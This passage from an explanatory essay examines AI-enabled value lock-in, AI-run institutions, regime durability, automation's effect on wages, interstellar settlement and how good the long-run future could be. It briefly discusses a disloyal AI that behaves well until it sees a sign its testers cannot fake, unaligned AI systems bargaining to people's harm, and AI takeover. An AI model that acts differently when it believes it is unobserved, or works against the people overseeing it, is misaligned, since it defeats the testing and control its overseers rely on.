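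The institution could respond by asking a fresh copy of the original system to judge. It could also give several fresh copies the facts in different orders. If they all agreed, the answer would probably follow from the original values, and if they disagreed, the answer would depend on something arbitrary. For routine work, the institution could reset systems often or have less experienced copies supervise the more experienced ones.

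These methods work best against random changes. If the original system had a flaw that a certain argument would trigger, every copy would share it, so a vote among the copies would not help. A disloyal system could also behave well until it saw something its testers could not fake, such as the factors of a number too large for them to factorise. As a last resort, the institution could refuse to consider troublesome questions or even stop all philosophical and technological progress. Finnveden and his co-authors think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to.

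The fourth premise assumes a power that already has uncontested military and economic dominance, perhaps because it won the race to superintelligence or because most of the world's powers set it up together. Natural disasters would be a small threat to it. Ord estimates the risk of one permanently destroying human civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 per century. At that rate, a civilisation would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years. AI systems would be more likely to survive, since the main danger from an asteroid or a huge volcanic eruption is dust that kills crops, and machines could run on nuclear power until the dust cleared.

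People who opposed the institution would be a greater threat, but it could watch them. Finnveden and his co-authors consider the extreme case of one AI guard for every person. In 2022, renting chips with at least roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, a year of constant surveillance would have cost about $88,000 per person and $700 trillion for the whole world, about seven times world output. If prices fell 100-fold, the cost would be about 7% of that output. This would take between 8 and 26 years if computing prices kept falling at past rates.

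They think far less surveillance would be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping its reach. They are most uncertain about hacking, because a single attack might do more damage where power is highly centralised.

They regard the premises about storage and enforcement as solid and those about faithful AI as somewhat less certain. They are especially confident that a society could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, since it could do so by stagnating completely. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

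### Why past regimes ended

Human history offers no example of this kind of stability. But regimes ended for particular reasons, and AI could weaken many of them:

| Cause | Example | What AI could change |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders die | Soviet and Chinese communism changed after their leaders died | AI enforcers do not age, and better medicine might keep a leader alive |
| Supporters desert | Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament in 1991 | Robot soldiers would not desert if their makers had aligned them successfully |
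| The people revolt | Crowds helped to overthrow the French monarchy | A regime with enough loyal robots could defeat any uprising |
| Foreigners intervene | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years | Little, unless the regime has no strong rivals or can easily hold them off |
| Technology spreads new values | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | The regime could control research, or inventions might eventually run out |
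| New generations think differently | Young voters replace old ones | Designers could choose the values of new minds |

Removing one of the six causes doesn't prolong a regime much. Suppose each has a 1% chance of ending the regime in any year. The regime would then last about 17 years on average. Making its leader immortal would raise that only to 20 years, while removing five of the six causes would raise it to 100. The paper cites an unpublished analysis with a similar result, in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged. The economist Bryan Caplan, by contrast, considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China.

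Foreign intervention is the hardest cause of collapse for a regime to remove on its own. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A regime with perfectly loyal robots would not need its officials' faith, but a rival with better robots could still threaten it.

### What risk of collapse is low enough?

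A regime can last a very long time without being invulnerable. Much depends on whether its risk of collapse stays constant or keeps falling.

A regime with a constant 0.1% risk of falling each year, which is low by historical standards, still has an even chance of falling within about 690 years, since 0.999^690 is about 0.5. Its chance of lasting 10,000 years is about 1 in 22,000.

Suppose the risk that a regime ends is 1% in the first century and halves every century after that. The total risk would never exceed 2%, so the regime would probably last indefinitely. Even if the risk stopped falling at 1 in 100,000 per century, the regime would have an even chance of lasting about seven million years.

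Nobody knows whether a regime run by AI would become more vulnerable or less as it aged. It might become less vulnerable as it learned from failed plots and as potential rivals disappeared. But *Will World Government Rot?*, a post by the economist Robin Hanson on his blog Overcoming Bias, cites a 2023 study which found that premodern states became more vulnerable with age.

Someone can think the constant risk is much more likely and still take lock-in seriously. Suppose she gives a 90% chance to a constant risk of 0.1% a year and a 10% chance to a risk that halves every century. She should then give the regime nearly a 10% chance of lasting 10,000 years, almost all of it from the case she thinks is less likely.

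### Lock-in escape velocity

MacAskill, who co-wrote the paper on the technology explosion, thinks a regime could become permanent in stages. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he imagines leaders of a world government who can at first keep power for only 10 years. They use that time to secure the next 20 years, and those 20 years to secure the next 40. They have reached "lock-in escape velocity", because each period in power gives them enough time to secure a longer one.

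Suppose the leaders have a 90% chance of getting through each period, the first period lasts 10 years, and every later one is twice as long as the one before. They then have a 35% chance of lasting ten periods, or more than 10,000 years, and a 12% chance of lasting twenty, or more than 10 million years. This assumes that they become much better at holding power, since a 90% chance of surviving the tenth period, which lasts 5,120 years, means a risk of only about 0.002% a year.

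MacAskill lists two groups of developments that could make such persistence possible. The first would give people more control over the future:

- **AI-run institutions.** A dominant power could align an AI system with a constitution and give it the means to enforce it. MacAskill compares consulting the original system to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.
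- **Immortality.** If Stalin had been able to upload his mind, he could have staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.
- **Designed minds.** A dictator could choose the preferences of new AI systems, and perhaps eventually of children. He would not need to spy on citizens who were certain never to rebel.
- **Self-modification.** A religious zealot could make his own faith unshakeable, so that no evidence would ever change his mind.

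The second group of changes would remove sources of disruption. A single group might come to dominate the world, or technology might make territory so easy to defend that no one could conquer anyone else. Technological progress could also slow once people had made most of the possible inventions.

MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. Suppose a well-informed observer today gives even odds to a good future and a worthless one. The variance would fall by a third if she were 79% sure by 2100 which would happen. That would leave much undecided, but it would be a larger fall than in most centuries. MacAskill attributes most of the reduction to causes other than extinction or an AI takeover. His estimate is a personal judgement, not derived from a model.

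### Would the effects wash out?

A common objection is that the effects of anything people do now will eventually fade, as those of most ancient wars and laws seem to have done. MacAskill replies that constant change in the past does not imply constant change in the future. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in one slot.

The ball settles because friction slows it, but society may have nothing similar. MacAskill's case therefore depends on his reasons for expecting the sources of change to run out. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he compared the present to molten glass that people can shape before it sets. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls three of the book's claims contentious: that society is relatively plastic now, that people can shape future values, and that early plasticity tends to give way to rigidity.

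People who object that the effects of our actions fade over time often treat extinction as an exception. MacAskill is less sure that its effects would last. If people died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he puts the chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe at about 50%. Together, these estimates leave about a 25% chance that nobody would replace humanity. If any replacement would be as good as a human civilisation, preventing extinction is worth only about a quarter as much as it would be if humanity were certain not to be replaced.

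Most people would reply that human civilisation would probably be better than the alternatives. This view is reasonable, but it implies that events this century could predictably affect the quality of the distant future. So does the belief that an AI takeover would be bad in the long run, since the AI systems would probably go on to build a civilisation of their own.

### Drift, rot and rivals

Hanson thinks immortality alone would not keep values stable. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, he points out that cities, clubs and companies can last indefinitely, yet their values often change. Software does not die either, but it becomes harder to maintain as people adapt it to new hardware and customers.

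Finnveden and his co-authors could reply that organisations change because new people join them with aims of their own, whereas an AI-run institution could restore its staff from a stored copy. This is a good answer for an institution meant to follow its founders' views exactly, but restoring the staff would also preserve the founders' mistakes. In 1896 the US Supreme Court held that the constitutional guarantee of equal protection allowed racial segregation. In 1954 it held that segregated public schools violated the same guarantee, whose wording had not changed. If an AI system had preserved the 1896 reading to prevent drift from its designers' views, it would have prevented a change that most people now consider progress.

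An institution that kept thinking about ethics would face a different problem. If moral questions have correct answers, such institutions might all reach similar conclusions, whatever values they started with. Finnveden and his co-authors accept that people could then lock in a wide variety of values only by forbidding some kinds of inquiry.

Competition could also undo a fixed order. An institution that spends heavily on checking its systems, or refuses to use new technology, will fall behind a rival that does neither. This is why the argument starts with a dominant power that has no serious rivals. MacAskill adds two ways several powers could keep their positions. Territory might become much easier to defend than to attack, or countries might sign treaties enforced by AI systems on both sides. Past advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, were temporary, so the first would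 require a lasting limit on what weapons can do.

Hanson thinks competition can fix values without anyone choosing them, because in a stable environment the values that spread best would eventually become the most common. But he guesses that values would converge much faster if a central power regulated the competition.

He also suspects that a world government would decay. Legal systems tend to become more complicated and harder to change, and industries dominated by a few firms innovate less. In the sixth century the Roman emperor Justinian had to have his legal code restructured and simplified. Decay would make a world government worse at its job but might not bring it down. Neighbours could conquer a weak premodern state, but a world government would have none. Hanson has since written in *Beware Competent World Govt*, on Overcoming Bias, that he had missed the most worrying case, a world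 government that is competent and has bad values.

Alien civilisations are the one rival that a dominant power on Earth could not rule out. Hanson expects it to face them in about a billion years, and concludes that "forever" is not at issue. Finnveden and his co-authors agree that aliens are the most likely thing to disrupt an otherwise permanent order. But a billion years is about 200,000 times as long as recorded history, which is far too long for the regime's opponents to wait.

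### Would rulers want permanence?

A ruler might not want to control the distant future. Finnveden and his co-authors accept that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution they could not later change. A dictator might also hand back power, or come to doubt his own values.

On the path MacAskill describes, a ruler could make his regime permanent without ever choosing to, by deciding again and again to avoid losing power in the next few years. Fear would be a strong motive in a period of very fast change, when a new weapon or a persuasive new ideology could overthrow him within months. If medicine could extend his life indefinitely, he would also benefit personally from staying in power. History suggests that many rulers would at least try. In the thirteenth century Pope Innocent III launched a crusade to wipe out Catharism, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade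 killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe.

Finnveden and his co-authors add an argument that doesn't depend on any particular ruler. If there is a fixed chance every year that some group will set up an order that never ends, then over a long enough time it is almost certain to happen. The same reasoning implies that a regime with a fixed yearly chance of collapse will almost certainly collapse eventually. Both arguments are weak in assuming that the yearly chance stays fixed. The total chance of a permanent order could stay small if people kept getting better at preventing attempts to set one up.

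Lock-in may not need a plan. *Here Are The Pathways* describes one pathway in which a few companies gradually collect nearly all the income from AI labour, without anyone overthrowing a government. This concentration of power could last simply because nobody else had the means to end it.

### When stability is worth having

Some stability would protect things that most people value. A society that could not permanently prevent dictatorship would probably become one, given enough time. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that it might be good to secure basic human rights, for example, or to create an institution that resists all changes except those made through democratic voting and moral reflection. Germany's constitution already works partly like this, because it forbids amendments that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity.

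MacAskill calls this the lock-in paradox. People may need to lock in some institutions to prevent somebody from locking in everything. He thinks the founders of the United States may already have influenced the distant future. They wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted for more than two centuries, and those values could persist for far longer if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI-run institutions on them.

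The example also shows that such institutions would need to preserve the ability to change the rules. The original US constitution protected slavery and required free states to return people who had escaped from it. The country abolished slavery by amendment in 1865, after a civil war. If an AI system had enforced every clause of the 1787 constitution except the one that allows amendments, slavery would have remained legal.

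Hanson objects that any central power strong enough to protect free debate and stop some countries from overwhelming others would also be strong enough to make its own values permanent. He says MacAskill does not consider this risk. A guardian with narrow powers, able to prevent conquest but not to run schools or courts, would be less dangerous than a world government with general powers. But the guardian would still need enough force to stop any country, and somebody would have to keep it within its limits.

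### Keeping an order open to revision

If nobody knows which values deserve to last, one precaution is to make commitments expire. Thomas Jefferson thought that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, because the earth "belongs always to the living generation". He took the number from mortality tables, which implied that half the adults alive at any time would die within that period. If people stopped ageing, the time limit could no longer be set this way, but the principle that each commitment needs fresh consent would still make sense.

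In a fast takeoff, a law set to expire after a fixed number of years could last far too long. If progress were ten times as fast as today, a 20-year law would last through 200 years' worth of change at today's pace. Forethought therefore suggests that a law could instead expire after the world had done a certain amount of computing. It considers temporary rules especially suitable for questions that people don't yet know enough to decide well, such as the rights of AI systems.

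An expiry date on emergency powers is useful only if someone other than the ruler decides whether to renew them. The law that let Hitler's government legislate without parliament was due to expire in 1937. By then the Reichstag contained only his supporters and approved guests, and it renewed the law that year and again in 1939. AI could make an expiry date harder to evade if developers trained a country's police and military systems to stop obeying an emergency government on a fixed date unless an independent body renewed its powers. But the government would have a strong reason to retrain the systems before that date, so others would need to control changes to them.

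Control of those changes could be divided between several institutions. Suppose an AI system enforces a constitution, and any change to its instructions needs a majority vote of five independent institutions. If each has a 10% chance of falling under a would-be dictator's control, he has about a 0.9% chance of controlling at least three. Requiring all five to agree would make capture nearly impossible, but it would also make mistakes hard to correct. If each institution has a 70% chance of supporting a needed correction, a majority will approve it 84% of the time, but all five will do so only 17% of the time. These figures assume that the institutions act independently, which they would not if one company supplied the AI advisers for all of them.

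People outside the institutions also need to be able to discuss alternatives. Forethought suggests building communication tools that governments could not easily censor, even using advanced AI, and giving citizens access to very capable AI advisers. These could help people notice a temporary measure becoming permanent while they could still vote against it.

Delay would give people more time to find their errors. In a February 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill argued that people know too little about the best possible future to aim directly for it, and that trying to make today's best guesses permanent could lock in mistakes that nobody can yet see. Finnveden and his co-authors note that a society could become stable gradually, first preventing catastrophes and then deciding over hundreds of years what else to preserve. But the same gradual process could lead to a dictatorship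 if only a small group made the decisions. A country that waited would also need assurance that its rivals were waiting too, so an agreement to leave the future open might need strong and lasting enforcement.

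## What might the long-run future look like?

A lasting order could take very different forms. Bostrom's *The Future of Humanity* sorts humanity's prospects into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. Each describes how far a civilisation gets, but who runs it is a separate question. The main possibilities differ in how many independent centres of power there are and in who holds authority:

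| | One centre of power | Many centres of power |
|---|---|---|
| People hold authority | A world under one human government | A lasting balance between countries |
| AI systems hold authority | A world governed by AI | Several AI powers that bargain with one another |
| Nobody in particular holds authority | A world order that nobody can reform | Competition that nobody steers |

MacAskill, in Forethought's essay on path-dependence, expects an intelligence explosion to leave one country or alliance far more powerful than any other. If people still controlled it, the world would in effect have one human government, democratic or not. People might instead keep authority in many countries. MacAskill thinks a strong advantage for defenders could create a lasting balance of this kind.

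The handover that Bentham's Bulldog defends would produce a single government of machines if the AI systems acted as one. Yudkowsky expects several powerful, unaligned systems would bargain with one another in ways that harm people.

A world government could also decay, as Hanson suspects it would, and leave a single order that nobody could reform. If there are many centres of power, competition between them may decide what happens. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) describes space colonists whose behaviour comes to depend on what spreads fastest between the stars, regardless of what the first colonists wanted. Gradual disempowerment could have a similar result on Earth.

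Some arrangements fall between two cells. If an AI system enforces a constitution that people wrote, the system holds day-to-day authority, but people hold final authority as long as they can amend the constitution.

### When little is left to invent

Technological maturity is the hypothetical point at which a civilisation has found all the major technologies it will ever find. After that, new inventions would no longer disrupt governments and economies. Forethought's essay argues that change would slow even earlier, because fewer possibilities would remain unexplored.

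Suppose the inventions still to come amount to 1,000 years of progress at today's pace, and AI finds a tenth of those remaining every year. In the first year, it makes a century's worth of progress. After 22 years it has found 90% of them, and in the 45th year it finds less than people now find in a year. If there were 100 times as many inventions to find, progress would fall below today's pace only 44 years later.

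The assumption that the tenth stays constant matters more than the size of the stock. If the last discoveries needed experiments that took decades, the slow period would arrive later and the final inventions might take centuries. Technology might also stop well short of what physics allows if some things prove impossible to automate or build. In either case, a mature civilisation could still change its laws, religion or rulers, so maturity removes only one cause of upheaval.

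### Wages and ownership

During the fast period, most people would depend on what happened to their pay. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models output as

Y = K^α [H^ρ + (φa)^ρ]^((1−α)/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

K is physical capital, such as buildings and machines, and α is its share of output. H is human labour, a is the amount of AI, and φ is how productive the AI is. The elasticity σ measures how easily AI and people can replace each other. More AI lowers labour's share of output whenever σ is above 1, but it lowers wages only when σ is above 1/α, which is 3 if α is one third.

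Suppose AI at first does as much work as people, and then grows 100-fold while physical capital stays the same. With α at one third, the formula gives:

| Elasticity between people and AI | Change in wages | Labour's share of output, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Up 212% | 33% and 66% |
| 2 | Up 77% | 33% and 6% |
| 5 | Down 40% | 33% and 2% |
| Perfect substitutes | Down 73% | 33% and 1% |

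Full automation corresponds to the last row. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) finds the same pattern in a different model, where the price of AI sets the wages of workers it can replace, and those wages fall as AI becomes more productive.

If physical capital also grew 100-fold, wages in the last row would rise by about 26%, because every worker, human or AI, would have more equipment. An industrial explosion might supply that equipment. But developers can copy software much faster than anyone can build a factory, so AI would probably multiply faster than the equipment, at least at first.

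Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, are more optimistic about the effect of automation so far. They prove that in a competitive economy the labour share that gives the highest wages depends only on the amount of capital per worker. In the simplest textbook case, the wage is

w = s × k^(1−s)

where s is labour's share and k is capital per worker. If k is 10, the wage is 1.5 when labour's share is 60%, 1.6 when it is 43%, and 0.8 when it is 10%. They estimate that the share is still above its best level in the United States and eleven other industrialised countries, so more automation should raise wages there. They also credit the falling share with 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. But in the example the wage falls again once the share drops below 43%, and without more capital it reaches zero when the share does, so the finding offers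 little comfort about full automation.

If wages made up a smaller share of income, people's incomes would depend more on what they own. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) points out that everybody has one brain, whereas a few people own much of the capital, and fewer still own AI services. If the poorer half of a country earned 30% of all wages and 2% of all income from capital, it would receive about 19% of output when wages made up 60% of output, and about 3% when they made up 5%. If output had grown tenfold between the two, the poorer half would be about 80% better off than before, but its share would have fallen by more than four-fifths.

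Taxes could change that result. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* finds that because output grows during the transition, governments could make every worker better off. In its model, the people who build AI and work alongside it gain the most, since AI production needs their labour. Once AI systems did the research themselves, this group would lose its advantage, and nearly all the money to compensate workers would have to come from owners.

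### How far growth could go

*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) puts humanity's present power use at about 12 trillion watts. Earth receives about 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight, and the Sun emits about 4 × 10^26 watts in total. If power use doubled every year, as output does in Binder's basic case, then after 14 years it would equal the sunlight reaching Earth, and after 45 years it would equal everything the Sun emits.

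Another 37 doublings would equal the output of all the stars in the Milky Way. But the galaxy is about 100,000 light years across, so no civilisation could collect that energy in 37 years. Because a civilisation can expand no faster than light, the volume it can reach grows at most with the cube of time. After 1,000 years, that volume could grow by no more than about 0.3% a year, a tenth of the 3% growth that people now consider normal. Better technology could get more value from the same energy, but only until it reaches maturity.

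A civilization might gain more computation by waiting than by acquiring more territory. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to temperature, and the universe is cooling. Ord calculates that in 500 billion years the background temperature would be a trillionth of today's, so the same energy could in principle power a trillion times as much computation. Other researchers have questioned this strategy, and hardware might not work reliably at such low temperatures. If waiting did work, most of the thinking that ever took place would happen long after the period of rapid change.

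### Launching probes to other galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* (2013) that settling other galaxies would take surprisingly little energy. In their plan, robots start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury and use the power to mine the planet. They turn the material into solar collectors that orbit the Sun and beam back energy for more mining. Each batch of collectors takes five years, but the added energy speeds up mining, so the robots would take Mercury apart in about 31 years, removing most of its mass in the last four.

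Electromagnetic guns powered by these collectors then fire probes at every galaxy within reach. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator, a machine that could land on an asteroid and build copies of itself and larger machines. Nearly all the rest of the probe's mass is fuel for stopping. A fission-powered probe weighs 35 tonnes, over a million times as much as its replicator.

| Rocket used for stopping | Speed, as a share of light speed | Galaxies within reach | Launch time, 30-gram replicator | Launch time, 500-tonne replicator |
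|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The launch times assume that all the collectors' energy goes into the launches, and that the guns turn half of it into motion. They also assume two probes per galaxy at the lower speeds and 40 at the highest, because a collision with a speck of dust could destroy a probe travelling that fast.

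The calculation shows that known physics permits such a launch, but nobody has built such a replicator or an antimatter rocket. The 500-tonne figure comes from a cautious 1980 design, and even with a replicator that heavy, the launches would take only thousands of years. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about the amount of dust and the efficiency of the rockets the weakest. With ten times as much large dust, probes would struggle to get beyond the Local Group, the 55 or so nearby galaxies that include our own.

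Ord estimates that something leaving now at the speed of light could reach about 20 billion galaxies. This is less than 5% of the galaxies in the observable universe, because the universe's expansion carries the rest away too fast. His total is much higher than Armstrong and Sandberg's, partly because he counts more than twice as many galaxies in the observable universe and partly because their probes lose speed as they coast through expanding space. Ord's limits assume that the expansion will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model predicts, but he warns that the model is not settled.

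How much matter a civilisation could reach depends far more on how fast it travels than on how early it sets out. At 10% of light speed, it could reach only a thousandth as much as it could at nearly light speed. Each year of delay puts about three galaxies out of reach, or one part in 5 billion of the reachable total. A million years of delay would reduce that total by about 0.02%. Ord concludes that even a tiny improvement in safety, or in what people do when they arrive, would be worth waiting for.

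### Could the first settlers keep what they took?

Rivals might rush to settle space even though physics gives them little reason to hurry. Forethought's essay suggests that star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack, in which case the first owners could hold them indefinitely. If the first to arrive could claim a star system, whoever was most powerful when settlement began would keep that power. If governments auctioned the stars, the richest bidders would get them, so the distribution of wealth in a single decade could decide who owned most of the galaxy.

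Some expect settled space to be less stable than this. An essay in the magazine Nautilus uses evolutionary biology and international relations theory to argue that spreading into space could raise the probability of human annihilation. Torres made the same case in an academic journal. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to Torres, calls the picture "largely flawed and unpersuasive" and warns that such arguments could delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

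The physics of an interstellar attack does not clearly favour attackers or defenders. A probe travelling at 99% of light speed would arrive soon after the light from its launch, so defenders ten light years away would have about five weeks' warning. At half the speed of light, they would have ten years. The 5-kilogram antimatter probe in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would carry about as much energy as 650 megatons of TNT, 13 times the largest bomb tested. An attacker could therefore do enormous damage without slowing down. Capturing a star system would be harder, because the attacker would have to stop there and face defenders who could use the energy of a whole star and spread their equipment widely. Which side would win depends on weapons that nobody has designed.

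### Would competition leave anything that people value?

Hanson imagines colonists who land near a star, build up resources and launch "seeds" towards other stars. He assumes that they have varied values, that colonies act independently, and that whoever reaches an unclaimed star first gets it. Colonists who spend resources on anything other than expansion fall behind, so if this goes on long enough, the leading edge of settlement will consist only of those who travel at the highest speed they can sustain. On average, just one of the seeds launched from a star survives to found a new colony.

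Small differences are enough for this. Suppose one culture founds ten new colonies from each old one and another founds nine because it spends a little more on art. After 100 generations, the first has about 38,000 times as many colonies as the second. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that a civilisation able to fire probes directly at distant galaxies would need only about two generations to reach everything. After two generations, the first culture would have only 1.23 times as many colonies as the second, so selection would have little effect.

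Selection could still act on the first launch. The blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) describes two hypothetical civilisations that start expanding from nearby places at about the same time. One wants to fill star systems with happy lives and the other wants only to expand as fast as possible. With Armstrong and Sandberg's figures for fusion rockets, the pure expanders might have almost no advantage, since the other civilisation could match them by giving up six hours of energy and then go back to what it valued.

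That answer fails if rivals can use more energy to travel faster. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, a fusion-powered probe that could stop from 99% of light speed would have to weigh about 1.3 trillion kilograms, and launching one would take the collectors about three hours. Sending 40 to each of 4.1 billion galaxies would take nearly 60 million years. *Space races* notes that their model doesn't optimise for speed and that competition might lead to different strategies. How much of the universe a race would burn up therefore depends on how good rockets can get. The amount would be small with antimatter, but could be enormous with fusion alone.

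Bostrom thinks a single authority could prevent such a race. Hanson (2008) also thinks the outcome depends on how strongly people's descendants coordinate during a crucial era. If they coordinate only weakly, he expects them to compete as genes and tribes do in nature.

The authority would have to act early, because it could not supervise distant colonies. By Ord's figures, anything that travels more than about 8 billion light years from Earth can never send back even a signal. The authority could instead give every probe the same fixed instructions before launch. This is easier with two generations of probes than with 100, and Armstrong and Sandberg think one decision-maker could keep control of the whole project this way. But a single group that escaped with a few fast probes might stay out of reach forever. Hanson's objection to a strong central power on Earth would also apply to an authority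 able to stop every such group.

### Physics and motives

The size of the reachable universe, the Sun's output and the energy of a moving probe rest on well-tested physics. The machines are extrapolated from that physics. We can only guess whether anyone would launch them, what they would want from other galaxies and whether they would fight over those galaxies, because the answers depend on the motives of minds that may be very unlike human ones.

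People who doubt that advanced civilisations would expand have to assume that almost no one in them would want to. Armstrong and Sandberg reply that a few enthusiasts, a religious group or people fleeing a hostile government would be enough to start an expansion.

A single authority might decide for everyone to leave the galaxies alone. But Armstrong and Sandberg point out that even rulers with no use for the rest of the universe might fear what escaped groups or aliens would do with it, and could send probes everywhere to keep others out.

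## Would the long-run future be a good one?

Even if people survived the arrival of superintelligence, escaped tyranny and settled other galaxies, they could still make poor use of what they had. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, argue that a future in which AI had ended poverty and disease and let everybody live as they liked could still miss most of the value it might have had, and that its inhabitants might never notice.

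Their test case is a future they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds hardly suffer.

Moorhouse and MacAskill rate futures on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. They define the best feasible future as one so good that there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing better. A future is worth 0.4 if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 40% chance of the best feasible future and a 60% chance of extinction. They call a future worth at least 0.9 a eutopia.

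If common-sense utopia is worth less than 0.1, a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction would be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Most people would find that absurd, and Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion is counterintuitive. They add that even if a gamble is better in this sense, it might be wrong to take it on other people's behalf.

### How one mistake could be enough

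Their main argument is that a single moral error could remove most of a future's value. One example comes from population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes. The total view adds up everyone's wellbeing. A critical-level view counts only wellbeing above some threshold and subtracts any shortfall below it. Suppose a society can support either 10 billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each or a trillion people with a wellbeing of 5 each:

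| | 10 billion people at 100 | 1 trillion people at 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 1 trillion | 5 trillion |
| Critical-level view, threshold of 10 | 900 billion | −5 trillion |

A society could choose either the smaller or the larger population without any of its members being unhappy with the choice. But choosing the smaller one would lose four-fifths of the possible value if the total view is right, and the larger one would be worse than extinction if the critical-level view is right.

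People could also be wrong about what makes a life go well. If only pleasant experience matters, a civilisation of artists and scholars wastes resources that could have supported far more bliss. If knowledge and friendship matter too, a galaxy of blissful machines with neither is nearly worthless. People might also ban the most valuable goods because they seem unnatural, or fill the universe with identical lives when variety matters.

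Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore suggest treating the value of the future as a product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. If there are five independent requirements and people meet each one halfway, the result is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03

or about 3% of the possible value. Doing well on average doesn't help much. Six factors of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 have an average of 0.78 but a product of 0.02. When each of five factors is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, only about 1.5% of futures are even half as good as the best one in a thousand.

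The 3% result depends on multiplying the five factors and on treating them as independent. If the value of the future were the average of the factors, meeting each halfway would leave 50%. The expected value would also be 50% if good institutions and good advice determined all five factors, so that people got either everything right or everything wrong with equal chances, even though each factor would still average one half. Moorhouse and MacAskill's toy model shows only that value could be fragile in this way. It also can't represent futures worse than extinction, because no factor falls below zero.

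### The moral status of AI systems

People could give AI systems too little moral consideration or too much. A being has moral status if its interests matter for their own sake, and nobody knows which AI systems, if any, would have it. If some do and the law treats them like other software, their owners could copy them, put them to work and delete them at will. Digital minds may come to vastly outnumber people, so most lives could be much worse than they might have been, even if none involved suffering. Owning such a being might also be wrong in itself, even if it enjoyed its work.

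The opposite mistake would be to give AI systems too much power. Suppose a million of them get the vote and their number doubles every month. After about 13 months they would outnumber the world's 8 billion people and could outvote them on everything. If human values are distinctively important, that society might lose almost everything worth having. If the systems have no experiences, a galaxy full of them would be worth no more than an empty one, on views that value only experience.

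Caution doesn't clearly favour either digital minds or people. Suppose there are 1,000 digital minds for every person, and a 1% chance that each matters as much as a person. On average, they would count for ten times as much as all the people. That seems a strong reason to protect them, but acting on it would let a 1% possibility outweigh the certain interests of everyone alive. A law could protect AI systems from suffering without giving them votes. This would avoid the worst outcomes for both, but leave open how much to spend on AI welfare.

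AI systems themselves may not be able to settle whether they deserve moral consideration. Groups that suffered injustice in the past often won their rights by protesting and striking, but developers could design digital minds that never complain. Owners who profit from these systems would also have a motive to train AI advisers to describe the systems as mere tools.

### Diminishing returns

The case that a good future is a narrow target looks weaker if value has diminishing returns. On the total view, a second galaxy of happy people is worth as much as the first, so an ideal society confined to the Milky Way would achieve only about one 20-billionth of the value humanity could reach. Someone who finds this fanatical might think that value has a ceiling, which one flourishing solar system nearly reaches.

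Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that most views with a ceiling are still demanding. If the ceiling applies to the whole universe, which probably contains vast numbers of alien civilisations, humanity's part is so small that each extra galaxy adds about as much as the last. If it applies only to the difference humanity makes, much depends on how the view combines good and bad. Suppose that

value = G/(1 + G) − B/(1 + B)

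where G is the number of stars surrounded by flourishing lives and B the number surrounded by equally intense misery. One good star is worth a half, so a great future looks easy to reach. But if humanity settles 10^22 stars and a single one goes bad, the value falls from almost 1 to a half. This view makes it easy to get enough good and almost impossible to keep out enough bad.

A view that subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling avoids this problem, because one bad star among 10^22 then makes no noticeable difference. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that a great future is easy to reach on such a view, but they find the view implausible. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled out the good elsewhere, one more happy star would raise the future from no better than extinction to half the maximum value. That result is strange, but so is the idea that one bad star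 could halve the value of the universe. Their survey shows that every view with a ceiling on value has uncomfortable results, but this is weaker evidence than they suggest that only a narrow range of futures would be great.

MacAskill has since moved some way towards diminishing returns. According to Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*, he was troubled that adding up wellbeing favours making as many copies as possible of whichever digital mind scores best. He now argues for "saturationism", the view that welfare stops adding value once enough similar lives exist. That would remove the case for endless copies, but a great future would presumably need many different kinds of good life.

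### Would people aim for the best?

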